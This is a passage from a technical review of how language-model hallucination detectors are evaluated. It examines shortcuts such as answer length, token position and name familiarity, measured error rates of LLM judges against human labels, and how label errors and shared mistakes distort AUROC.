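Sceptics argue that a marker can agree with a judge for the wrong reason, even if it was built without the judge's labels. If the marker's score and the judge's label both depend on something else, such as answer length, they will tend to match whether or not either is accurate.

A made-up case shows how much agreement this can produce. Take 100 short answers and 100 long ones, half of each false. The labels reject 30 of the short answers and 70 of the long ones. A "marker" that measures only length then has an AUROC against the labels of

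0.7 × 0.7 + ½ × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.70

Against the truth, its AUROC is 0.50.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that labelling errors only pull the measured AUROC towards 0.5 if they are unrelated to the marker's scores once the truth is fixed. If correct answers are more likely to be labelled incorrect when the marker scores them highly, the measured AUROC is too high. Their worked example of a shared influence on labels and scores is length. They suggest rare words as another, because these can make a model less certain and make a correct answer look less like the reference answer.

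A shortcut can also correlate with whether a claim is true. False claims may really be more common in long answers or late in a text, in which case the AUROC fairly measures how well the marker predicts them. The objection is then that a word count might predict them equally well.

### Length and word-overlap labels

Many detection papers have labelled answers by their word overlap with a reference answer instead of asking a judge. The usual measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. It then combines that sequence's share of the answer (precision) with its share of the reference (recall):

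F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) follows earlier work in counting an answer as a hallucination if this score is below 0.3. One of its examples asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference answer is "1813", and the model gives the right year in a sentence of 12 words. Precision is 1/12 and recall is 1, so the score is 0.15 and the correct answer counts as a hallucination. When the reference is one word, every correct answer longer than five words is counted as a hallucination. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.50 and passes when the reference is "24 episodes".

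The researchers collected answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to about 11,600 questions from three datasets. They labelled each answer twice, once by overlap and once by having GPT-4o-mini compare it with the reference. The table gives each detector's AUROC, averaged over the datasets, for prompts without example answers. The detectors eRank and LogDet measure how widely an answer's hidden states spread.

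| Detector | Llama, overlap labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, overlap labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
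| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

Answer length alone beat every detector under overlap labels. EigenScore and eRank, whose scores correlated with length at 0.76 to 0.89, were among the detectors that lost most under judge labels. Semantic entropy correlated less with length (0.44 and 0.63) and changed less. The paper's headline drop of 45.9% is for perplexity with Mistral on one dataset, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is relative to the lower score, and the drop relative to the original score is 31%.

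The researchers also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing their content. Four repetitions raised the AUROC against overlap labels from 0.852 to 0.964 on one dataset. People also checked 200 answers, chosen to include many where the two labels conflicted, and agreed far more with the judge than with the overlap score.

Answer length still had some predictive value under judge labels. When the prompt included example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. The paper's claim that length can rival or exceed semantic entropy holds on some datasets but not on average. Refusals may partly explain why length predicted hallucination for Llama, because the researchers counted them as hallucinations and a refusal is usually longer than a one-word answer. Llama refused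 about a fifth of the questions in two of the three datasets. Mistral refused few, so its wrong answers must have been longer for some other reason.

Santilli and colleagues found length less useful. It also did well under overlap labels in their tests, but it ranked last among the methods when a language model judged the answers. They had asked for a single brief sentence each time, so the answers probably varied less in length, which gave a detector less to use.

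A hallucination signal does not have to depend on response length, even where length predicts errors. On RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers written from supplied documents, Agnimo and colleagues found that one model's hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest, but they found no consistent relationship between length and the uncertainty scores they tested.

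### Position in a caption

With image captions, researchers can test detectors without a language-model judge, because people have already listed the objects in many standard test images. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had six models describe 5,000 such images. An object in a caption counted as hallucinated if it was not on the image's list. The researchers then compared seven detectors with a baseline that used only the object's token position in the caption.

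Position had an average AUROC of 0.797, or 0.805 when divided by the caption's length. Only two detectors scored above 0.797, at 0.813 and 0.812, and both use the model's attention. Three detectors that use hidden states scored between 0.732 and 0.795, while token entropy and token probability scored 0.719 and 0.703.

A detector can do well without using position, so the researchers edited captions to see which detectors relied on it. They chose objects from the fifth sentence onwards, deleted every earlier sentence, and recomputed the scores. This moves the object closer to the start of the caption but also removes the content of those sentences. In a second edit, they replaced the earlier sentences with filler unrelated to the image, which removes the content but roughly preserves the position. Comparing the two edits isolates the effect of position. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted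 for about 93% and 98% of the fall in score for the two attention-based detectors, and for 20% and 67% in two detectors that compare hidden states. One of the attention-based detectors adds up an object's attention to the earlier words of the caption, and a later object has more earlier words.

In the same model, the attention-based detectors performed almost as well when Chen and colleagues replaced the image with a blank grey one and kept the original caption, so they were evidently not checking the object against the picture. When the researchers then asked the model to describe the smallest or least obvious objects first, hallucinations appeared earlier in the captions and the detectors fell to near chance.

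These results do not carry over directly to probability-based markers, because the scores from token entropy and token probability stayed level or rose when the researchers deleted the earlier sentences. But the study shows that a detector can use hidden states or attention and still rely on something anyone could count.

### Familiar names and true answers

A name's rarity is a less obvious shortcut. Models learn more about famous people than obscure ones, so a detector that measures only how familiar a name is will often be right. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states mainly reflect recall of what a model has learned, rather than truth.

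The researchers had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual statements, such as one naming the city where a person was born. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. If the probabilities changed more than they did for the average correct answer, the error was "associated", meaning that the model had drawn on something it had learned about the subject. An example is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears alongside his name. The remaining errors were "unassociated", like a guess about a stranger's birthplace. They then measured how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers.

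| Signal | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the name's hidden state | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

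Page views detected unassociated errors about as well as the model's own probabilities did, without any access to the model. On associated errors, both were close to guessing. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) similarly reports that every detector did worse when the names in a question and its answer occurred together more often, and that most were barely better than chance in the group where the names occurred together most often.

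The table supports the word "mainly" but not a stronger claim. On Llama's associated errors, page views were useless but the best probe scored 0.69, so hidden states contain some information beyond fame. Some of the overlap between these errors and correct answers follows from the definition, because Cheang and colleagues call an error associated only if it depends on the name as strongly as a typical correct answer does. Such errors made up only 16% of Llama's mistakes, but about 30% for the most popular subjects. The study covers only short completions.

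An earlier experiment on biographies suggests that familiarity explains warnings about a topic better than warnings about a sentence. *HALLUCANA* (Li, Dayanik and colleagues, 2024) trained one classifier on whether Falcon-7B answered questions correctly and another, the familiarity classifier, only on how often the entities involved appeared together in the training corpus. Before the model began to write, the familiarity classifier predicted the biography's accuracy slightly better than the correctness classifier (48 against 44, where 0 is random and 100 is perfect). On individual sentences it did clearly worse (23 against 38).

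*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) offers an account that fits both results. When the model has the relevant knowledge, its signal of truthfulness depends mostly on information flowing from the question to the answer. When it lacks that knowledge, the signal comes from patterns in the answer it has generated. On this account, familiarity affects how the signal arises but does not fully explain it.

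Detectors that read only the question are especially prone to using shortcuts. According to *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025), a detector might learn that a model does badly on history questions without detecting whether the model knows a particular answer. The paper proposes a method for estimating how much such shortcuts contribute in total. The question-only detector of Bhatnagar and colleagues would need a test of this kind before its score could count as evidence of the model's self-knowledge.

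### The over-commitment marker

Chakrabarti's marker uses no judge labels, but it could still share a shortcut with the judge. Unsupported claims become more common later in a response, and Chakrabarti counts the marker's agreement with this trend in its favour. A sceptic could object that the gap between the two models might grow with position for some other reason, for instance because longer text contains more phrasing that is typical of the generating model but less likely under the reference model. The marker would then agree with the labels without responding to particular fabrications.

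The trend is also weaker support than it seems. Chakrabarti calls it independent because it comes from a different set of prompts, but the same judge labelled both sets. If later claims tend to be more obscure and the judge wrongly rejects more of them, the same error would affect both the trend and the labels.

Chakrabarti reports neither a position-matched AUROC nor an AUROC for position alone. The paper checks response length and the number of claims only to show that its intervention did not reduce fabrications by producing shorter answers or fewer claims.

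The published trend allows a rough estimate of what position could contribute. Suppose claims are spread evenly through a response, and the share that is unsupported rises in a straight line by b from start to end, with an average of p. A score equal to the claim's position then has

AUROC = ½ + b / (12 p(1 − p))

For Qwen3-8B on LongFact++, the share rises from about 21% to 42%, so position alone scores 0.58. It scores 0.53 for the 0.6B model, 0.56 for the 1.7B model and 0.58 for the 4B model. Position alone therefore probably can't produce the marker's 0.68 to 0.71, though it could produce part of it. The marker also scored lowest on the 0.6B model, where position is least informative, but four models are too few to conclude much from this.

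Differences between topics could contribute more. The AUROC pools tokens from all responses, so it often compares claims about an obscure subject with claims about a well-known one. In the statistical model Chakrabarti fitted to the position trend, each response has its own baseline rate of unsupported claims, and these baselines vary widely (a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 in log-odds for these four models). A score that gave every claim in a response the same value, set by that baseline, could not distinguish between claims in the same response but would still have an AUROC of roughly 0.77 to 0.81.

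This is an upper limit, since no real marker could estimate the baselines exactly. The marker would also depend less on topic if Chakrabarti fitted its three states to each response separately, because a high score would then be high relative to the rest of that response. The paper does not make clear whether it did, and an AUROC calculated within each response would settle this.

### Testing for a shortcut

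The most direct control is matching, which means comparing each unsupported claim only with supported claims from the same response, at a similar position and about similarly well-known subjects. For short answers, researchers would match on length instead. In the example of 200 answers, matching on length cuts the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.50, because all the answers in a length group have the same score.

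Another control is a baseline that uses only surface features, such as position, length and the page views of the person named. Researchers would fit it on one set of responses and test it on another, then add the marker and report the gain. Chen and colleagues did this for position with LLaVA-1.5-13B. Position alone had an AUROC of 0.83 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.51. Adding all seven detectors raised these to 0.89 and 0.71, but the two attention-based detectors added nothing measurable to position. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing every new detector for vision-language models with position alone.

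Matching can also remove a real signal. If one fabrication leads to others, later claims are riskier, and a good marker should detect that added risk. Comparing only claims at the same position hides some of the marker's success in doing so. A lower AUROC after matching therefore doesn't prove that the rest of the agreement was spurious. A high matched AUROC may still reflect some shortcuts, because researchers can match only on features they have thought to measure.

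Defenders of internal signals can reply that a shortcut still helps predict which claims are false. Someone deciding which claims to check first may not care whether a score reflects falsehood or an obscure name, as long as the flagged claims are more often false. This is reasonable when new text resembles the text researchers tested the signal on, but not when a different prompt changes the order of a caption, or when users ask mostly about famous people, since a model can be wrong about familiar names too. And if a word count or a page-view lookup predicts errors equally well, there is little reason to read the model's internals.

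The reply fails when the marker is used as evidence that a judge is accurate, because the reason for their agreement then matters. A judge that rejected more of the claims late in a response, whether or not they were true, could agree with a position-dependent marker as closely as an accurate judge would.

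## How often the judge's labels are wrong

When a marker and a judge disagree, either may be wrong. People can settle some of these cases by labelling the same answers themselves. Several studies in 2025 and 2026 compared judges' labels with people's and found that the judges' error rates ranged from under 2% to over 40%. Much of this variation comes from differences in what information the judge was given, how long the text was and what the instructions counted as a hallucination.

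### Missing from the reference, or false

A judge of short answers usually has a reference answer of a few words. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) point out that such a judge can apply either of two rules. With R for the reference and c for a claim in the answer, they are:

- Faithfulness: the answer is hallucinated if R fails to support any c.
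- Correctness: the answer is hallucinated if R contradicts any c, or if any c is a specific detail (a name, date or number, say) that is false.

The rules produce different labels when a correct answer includes an extra true detail. Asked which city the River Yarra flows through, one model answered Melbourne and added that Melbourne is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. The reference answer is just "Melbourne". The human annotator accepted the model's answer, but GPT-5-mini, applying the faithfulness rule, labelled it a hallucination. GPT-5-mini accepted the answer after the researchers removed the extra detail.

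The researchers used another model to make the same cut in 140 answers that two people had accepted, deleting everything but the core answer. In the 138 usable cases, the share that the judge, GPT-5-mini, wrongly rejected fell from 53% to 23% (32 answers). True elaborations therefore caused more than half of the wrong rejections.

### Seven judges under two prompts

In the full comparison, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, giving 900 answers. One person labelled all of them by the correctness rule, and could look up details that the reference didn't settle. A second person labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.808 (95% interval 0.729 to 0.879). One of the two must be wrong in each of the 29 disagreements, so their average error rate on those 300 answers was at least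 about 5%.

Valjakka and colleagues then gave the answers to seven model judges, once with a prompt stating the faithfulness rule and once with a prompt stating the correctness rule. The table gives kappa as a range across the three answering models, and error percentages for all 900 answers combined. A false alarm is an answer that the judge rejected and the person accepted.

| Judge | Faithfulness: kappa | Wrong labels | False alarms among them | Correctness: kappa | Wrong labels | False alarms among them |
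|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 14% | 66% | 0.71–0.76 | 12% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 43% | 99% | 0.62–0.78 | 14% | 62% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 30% | 94% | 0.63–0.77 | 14% | 47% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39–0.59 | 25% | 77% | 0.60–0.69 | 17% | 42% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38–0.57 | 27% | 75% | 0.50–0.62 | 21% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.38 | 36% | 85% | 0.43–0.61 | 24% | 44% |
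| Llama-3-8B | 0.23–0.37 | 36% | 67% | 0.22–0.47 | 32% | 9% |

GPT-5.4 has the worst result under the faithfulness prompt, where it rejected 144 of the 147 acceptable answers by Mistral-7B. The prompt told it to count any unsupported claim as a hallucination and to use no outside knowledge, so it was mostly following instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 received the same prompt but labelled the answers almost as if it had been asked about correctness. A researcher could not tell from the labels alone which rule the judge had applied.

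A test with GPT-5-mini rules out the correctness prompt's greater length and decision tree as the reason it did better. Kappa was 0.71 for a short version of the correctness prompt and 0.74 for the structured one, compared with 0.41 and 0.31 for short and structured versions of the faithfulness prompt. However, judges miss more false answers under the correctness prompt. GPT-5-mini missed 66 of the 401 false answers with it, compared with 15 under the faithfulness prompt, where it missed few because it rejected nearly every answer. Llama-3-8B missed the most under the correctness prompt, 260, although it had applied the rule correctly in six simple test cases.

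Valjakka and colleagues conclude that every automated method agrees with a person much less than a second person does. This is clearly right for the weaker judges and for labels based on word overlap, which reached a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.47. The gap is less certain for the best judge, Claude Opus 4.7 under the correctness prompt. Its kappa, pooled over all 900 answers, works out at 0.75, which is inside the interval for agreement between the two people. Some of its apparent errors must also be the annotator's mistakes.

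The judges disagreed with the annotator more often on longer answers. Under the correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. On answers cut off by the length limit, their kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58, while the two people's was 0.75. The dataset could also explain part of this, since about three quarters of the cut-off answers came from TruthfulQA, where the two people also agreed less. But longer answers usually contain more details that the reference doesn't mention, and these judges had to check those from memory.

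### A judge that agreed with people 95% of the time

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) reports a much lower error rate for one of the same judges. They trained a detector that computes features from each token's hidden state and keeps each feature's highest value across the answer. GPT-5-mini supplied the training labels by comparing answers with references. The researchers tested this judge on 2,000 samples from TruthfulQA, which comes with human labels. It agreed with the human labels on 95.3% of the 1,853 samples that remained after filtering.

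| | People: incorrect | People: correct | Verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: incorrect (952) | 869 | 83 | 8.7% |
| Judge: correct (901) | 4 | 897 | 0.4% |

In almost all its mistakes, the judge labeled a sound answer "incorrect", typically one that was hedged or incomplete. Its "correct" labels were therefore far more reliable than its "incorrect" ones.

The filtering makes the judge look more accurate than its first verdicts were. Whenever GPT-5-mini rejected an answer, it checked the answer again from its own knowledge, and the researchers discarded the answer if it passed the second check. This removed 147 samples. The judge's first verdicts were right between 88.3% of the time, if people would have labelled all 147 answers correct, and 95.7% of the time, if people would have labelled them all incorrect.

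The result also doesn't carry over to other answers from the same dataset. The counts in the table give a kappa of 0.91, whereas Valjakka and colleagues measured 0.48 to 0.66 for GPT-5-mini on TruthfulQA, even with the correctness prompt. Their models wrote freely, and about two thirds of the answers hit the length limit. Fujikawa and Sato used samples that people had already labelled, because they could not feasibly label enough of their own models' answers. On the datasets where they tested their detectors, they filtered out answers on which the judge's two verdicts conflicted, which removed about 3% of TriviaQA answers and 18% to 25% of SQuAD answers.

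The researchers also tested whether the detectors depended on this particular judge. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 relabel 3,600 test answers, then rescored the detectors without retraining them. The two judges agreed on 94.1% of the answers. The average AUROC of the max-pooling detector fell from 0.897 to 0.879, and the other six detectors lost 0.013 to 0.024. The losses were largest, at 0.04 to 0.06, on biomedical questions, where Sonnet more often accepted lists that were partly correct. When Sonnet also ran a web search for each of the 2,013 less clear-cut answers, the max-pooling detector scored 0.883.

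As with the probes of Obeso and colleagues, the small change under a second judge doesn't show that either judge was accurate, since both judges here used the same reference answers.

### When the benchmark's labels are wrong

Judges can also look worse than they are, because the labels used to grade them contain errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a commercial judge that returns only a verdict and probabilities. One test used the HaluEval benchmark, in which the judge sees a question, a passage of evidence and an answer, and its verdict is checked against the benchmark's label of supported or hallucinated. On a subset of 240 answers, JEV appeared to be wrong 30 times and GPT-6 Astra 32 times.

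A member of the research team then reviewed all 36 answers on which at least one judge had contradicted the label, without seeing the labels or the verdicts. Both judges had contradicted the label on 26 of them. The reviewer agreed with the judges on 24 of these, agreed with the label on one, and was undecided on one. In 23 of the 24, the answer had been labelled hallucinated although the evidence supported it, and in the other the error was the reverse. With the corrected labels, JEV was wrong on 10 of the 240 answers and GPT-6 on four, so their accuracy rose from about 87% to 95.8% and 98.3% respectively.

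This audit was not independent, because the reviewer belonged to the team and one of the paper's authors settled the doubtful cases. But the reviewer does not seem to have simply favoured the judges. In a separate test on choosing the better of two answers to hard problems, both judges disagreed with the label in 15 cases, and the review found them right in only one.

A bigger limitation is that the reviewer looked mainly at disagreements. The reviewer checked only six of the 204 HaluEval answers on which the label and both judges agreed. All six labels were right, but that would happen about half the time even if one label in ten were wrong. So the corrected accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

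### Judges without the right source

GPT-6 did well on HaluEval when it was given the relevant passage. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how judges perform without one, keeping their instructions the same and changing only the material they saw. The cleanest test used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The paper reports balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it accepts, so guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest but scored about the same without the document.

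A reference text can't always replace the source document. On sentences from news summaries, a judge that saw only the summary wrongly flagged 80% of the correct sentences. The rate was 31% when the judge also saw the original article, 85% when it saw a human-written reference summary instead, and 70% when it saw both. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a reference summary is only one of many good summaries, so a true sentence about something it leaves out looks unsupported. The reference did help on questions with one right answer, where balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with a supporting passage and 0.645 with only the question.

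Giving the judge the wrong source can be worse than giving it none. The judge made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer when it had documents that belonged to a different question, compared with 12.4 when it had no documents and 7.5 when it had the right ones. These counts are all high because they pool three runs. The judge also found 76% of the real errors with the wrong documents and 61% with none, apparently because it was objecting to more of the text. Mixing the right source with up to ten irrelevant documents did much less harm, lowering the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points.

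The results on news summaries and wrong documents are less certain than those on the 1,100 claims, because a small language model decided whether each of the judge's complaints matched an error that people had marked. When a second model repeated this matching on the news summaries, the share of errors the judge caught came out about 20 percentage points lower, both with and without the article.

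Judges do worst on open-ended prose with nothing to check it against. Li and colleagues gave three judges 200 general chatbot responses, half of them labelled by people as hallucinated. The judges agreed with 53.5% to 56% of the labels, close to chance, yet gave their own verdicts an average probability of 0.91 to 0.96. Nobody re-examined these labels, and the errors in HaluEval's question-answering labels suggest that wrong labels may explain some of the disagreement.

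### Judges that search the web

A judge's agreement with people on short answers is weak evidence of how well it fact-checks long answers by web search, where it has no reference answer and must pick out claims, find the right pages and interpret them. One danger, suggested by Kumar and colleagues' experiment with wrong documents, is that a search may return a page about someone else with the same name. They did not test search itself.

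There is little human evidence on how accurate these judges are. The most direct check is still by Obeso and colleagues, who compared Claude's labels with one person's on 50 entities. In their larger test, which used edited Wikipedia passages, Claude wrongly rejected 16% of the true entities. Those passages are probably easier to verify than a chatbot's claims about an obscure subject.

Later work has reused these labels without checking them again. Fujikawa and Sato tested their detectors on long answers from LongFact++, the dataset that Obeso and colleagues built, and note that their 95.3% agreement on TruthfulQA does not apply to LongFact++. They label a whole answer as hallucinated if the judge marked at least 10% of its checked entities "Not Supported". Half of the answers by Llama-3.3-70B contain 14 or fewer checked entities, and two "Not Supported" verdicts are enough to label an answer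 with 14 as hallucinated.

A low error rate per entity can therefore produce a high error rate per answer. Suppose the judge wrongly marks 5% of true entities as unsupported, and these mistakes are independent. An answer with 14 entities, all true, then has a 15% chance of counting as hallucinated. At 16% per entity, the chance would be 68%. Only 45% of the 70B model's test answers are labeled hallucinated, so wrongful "Not Supported" verdicts must be rarer than 16% or fall mostly within the same answers. Some of the 16% may also have been verdicts of "Insufficient Information", which Fujikawa and Sato do not count.

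### Known error rates by setting

| Text the judge labelled | What the judge had | Measured error | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers of up to 128 tokens, correctness prompt | Reference answer | Three best judges reject 11–15% of sound answers and accept 12–16% of false ones | Valjakka and colleagues |
| The same answers, faithfulness prompt | Reference answer | The same judges reject 17–76% of sound answers and accept 1–11% of false ones | Valjakka and colleagues |
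| TruthfulQA samples, after filtering | Reference answer | Rejects 8% of sound answers and accepts 0.5% of false ones | Fujikawa and Sato |
| HaluEval answers, corrected labels | Passage of evidence | 2–4% of all labels | Li and colleagues |
| Claims from 11 datasets | Source document | 20–23%, averaged over supported and unsupported claims | Kumar and colleagues |
| The same claims | No document | 41–44%, averaged in the same way | Kumar and colleagues |
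| Entities in edited Wikipedia passages | Web search | Rejects 16% of true entities and misses 19% of inserted errors | Obeso and colleagues |
| Entities in long model answers | Web search | 16% disagreement with one person, on 50 entities | Obeso and colleagues |
| Atomic claims in long model answers | Web search | Not measured | Chakrabarti |

These error rates limit how much of the disagreement between a marker and a judge could come from the judge's errors. Under the bell-curve model, a marker with an AUROC of 0.70 and a midpoint cut-off disagrees with the judge on about 36% of claims. The judge can be at fault only on claims it mislabels. If it mislabels 14% of claims, as the better judges with reference answers do, its errors account for at most two fifths of the disagreement. For a web-search judge that mislabels 16%, the limit is a little under half. But the 16% comes from a sample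 of 50 entities, which is too small to rule out an error rate of 29%, and at that rate the judge's errors could account for up to four fifths of the disagreement. Chakrabarti's judge has no measured error rate, so no limit can be calculated for it.

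## What moderate agreement proves about the marker and the judge

Chakrabarti's judge has no measured error rate, so the main evidence for its labels is their agreement with the marker. To evaluate the marker or the judge from an AUROC of about 0.70, we need to know whether they make mistakes on the same claims.

### If their errors are unrelated

Let a be the share of "unsupported" labels that are wrong, and b the share of "supported" labels that are wrong. Assume conditional independence, which means that the marker's scores are unrelated to the judge's labels among fabrications, and also among sound claims.

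AUROC compares a random claim the judge rejected with a random claim it accepted. The marker's true AUROC, A, is the one it would have against perfect labels.

- Both labels are right with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The rejected claim then scores higher with probability A.
- Both labels are wrong with probability ab. The pair is the wrong way round, so the rejected claim scores higher with probability 1 − A.
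- Exactly one label is wrong with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Both claims are then fabrications, or both are sound, so the probability is ½.

Adding these up gives

observed AUROC = (1 − a − b) × A + (a + b)/2

The formula comes from *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015). Label errors multiply the marker's lead over guessing, A − ½, by 1 − a − b, which shrinks it. The table shows the true AUROC that an observed 0.70 implies for different judges.

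| "Unsupported" labels that are wrong (a) | "Supported" labels that are wrong (b) | Marker's true AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.70 |
| 8.7% | 0.4% | 0.72 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.75 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.83 |
| 30% | 30% | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0% | 1.00 |

The second row uses the error rates that Fujikawa and Sato found when they checked GPT-5-mini on TruthfulQA. A perfect marker would score 0.95 against a judge with those error rates. If Chakrabarti's judge were equally accurate, nearly all the disagreement would come from the marker's errors.

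The last two rows show how inaccurate the judge could be when the observed AUROC is 0.70. Since no marker's true AUROC can exceed 1, a + b can be at most 0.6. This rules out a judge that labels at random, for which a + b would be 1, but not one that gets three labels in ten wrong or one whose "unsupported" labels are mostly wrong. In general, a + b can be at most twice the distance between the observed AUROC and 1, so an observed 0.95 would limit it to 0.10. High agreement would be strong evidence for the judge if the errors were unrelated, but moderate agreement is weak evidence even then.

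Knowing more about the marker would tighten the limit on a + b. For example, if we knew that the marker's true AUROC was no higher than 0.80, a + b could be at most one third. We would need labels other than this judge's to establish that, and Chakrabarti reports none for the over-commitment marker.

### The same judge on different models

Audits of judges often report the share of sound claims that the judge rejects (f) and the share of fabrications that it accepts (m), which are not the same as a and b. Menon and colleagues give the conversion. If π is the share of claims that are fabrications and q the share that the judge rejects, then

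a = f(1 − π)/q and b = mπ/(1 − q)

The rarer fabrications are, the larger a becomes, because more of the rejected claims are sound. The effect could be large in Chakrabarti's data. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 16% of sound claims, the rate Obeso and colleagues found for their own judge on edited Wikipedia passages, and never accepts a fabrication. The AUROCs Chakrabarti reports would then imply the following.

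| Generating model | Claims the judge rejects | Rejections that would be wrong (a) | Observed AUROC | Implied true AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63% | 11% | 0.681 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 20% | 0.710 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41% | 28% | 0.713 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 35% | 0.714 | 0.83 |

Chakrabarti emphasizes that the AUROC is stable across all four models. With this judge, a stable AUROC would mean the marker improves considerably as the generating model grows. That would make the marker's weaker result on the smallest model, discussed earlier, even harder to explain. The calculation is rough because it applies error rates for claims to an AUROC for tokens, but it shows that the marker's accuracy can differ between models even when the AUROCs are similar.

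Wide labels also act like label errors. In the earlier example of five-token claims with one wrong token each, four fifths of the "unsupported" labels are errors if the aim is to find the wrong token. The formula gives a perfect marker an AUROC of 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 = 0.60, as before.

The formula implies that label errors shrink every marker's lead over guessing by the same factor, so the marker that scores higher against the judge would also score higher against the truth. A benchmark with a poor judge could therefore still rank markers correctly, provided the judge's errors are unrelated to any of the markers' scores. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) studies error rates that vary from item to item, as they do when a judge makes more errors on obscure subjects. Its guarantees about ranking require further conditions, including that the two error rates add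 up to less than 1 for every item.

### When they share errors

Conditional independence fails if the marker and the judge tend to flag the same sound claims, such as those with rare but real names. Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims are fabrications. The judge rejects 80% of the fabrications and 20% of the sound claims. The marker, reduced to a yes-or-no flag, catches 60% of the fabrications and flags 20% of the sound claims, so its true AUROC is 0.70. Each wrongly flags 160 sound claims. The table varies how many sound claims both wrongly flag, and keeps the marker's and the judge's errors on fabrications unrelated.

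| Sound claims that both flag | Observed AUROC | Raw agreement | Fabrications among the claims that both flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (expected by chance) | 0.59 | 66% | 75% |
| 80 | 0.70 | 75% | 55% |
| 160 | 0.88 | 91% | 38% |

The marker and the judge are each exactly as accurate in the last row as in the first. Agreement rises only because they make more of the same mistakes, so a claim that both flag is less likely to be a fabrication.

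In the middle row, half of the judge's "unsupported" labels are wrong. Someone who knew the judge's error rates and assumed independence would conclude that the marker's true AUROC is 0.95, when it is 0.70. Without independence, agreement also no longer limits the judge's errors. In the earlier example where both signals depended only on answer length, the AUROC was 0.70 even though neither signal was related to the truth.

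Two labellers can make errors on the same claims just because they find the same claims hard, even if they share no bias. Suppose both are always right on the easy half of a set of claims and right 60% of the time on the hard half. Each is right 80% of the time overall, and two labellers with that accuracy would agree on 68% of claims if their errors were independent across the whole set. These two agree on 76%, even if their errors on the hard claims are independent.

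Dependence can also make the observed AUROC lower than the formula predicts. This happens when the marker is especially accurate on the claims that the judge gets wrong. An AUROC of 0.70 could therefore understate or overstate the marker's accuracy.

*AtomCite* (2026) describes how shared errors reversed the ranking of two of its verifiers, which check whether a cited page supports a claim. When scored against automatic labels, a verifier that read only text extracted from the page appeared to do better than one that used the page image, because the text verifier's false alarms matched mistakes in the labels. Two people then reviewed the claims independently, without seeing the labels or the verdicts. They found that 73% of the labels disputed by the image-based verifier were wrong, compared with 2% of those that only the other verifiers disputed.

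### How often language models share mistakes

Most judges are language models, and much evidence shows that language models make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong option. They also tested what happens when one model grades another. They used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and counted another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected their right answers to questions it got wrong.

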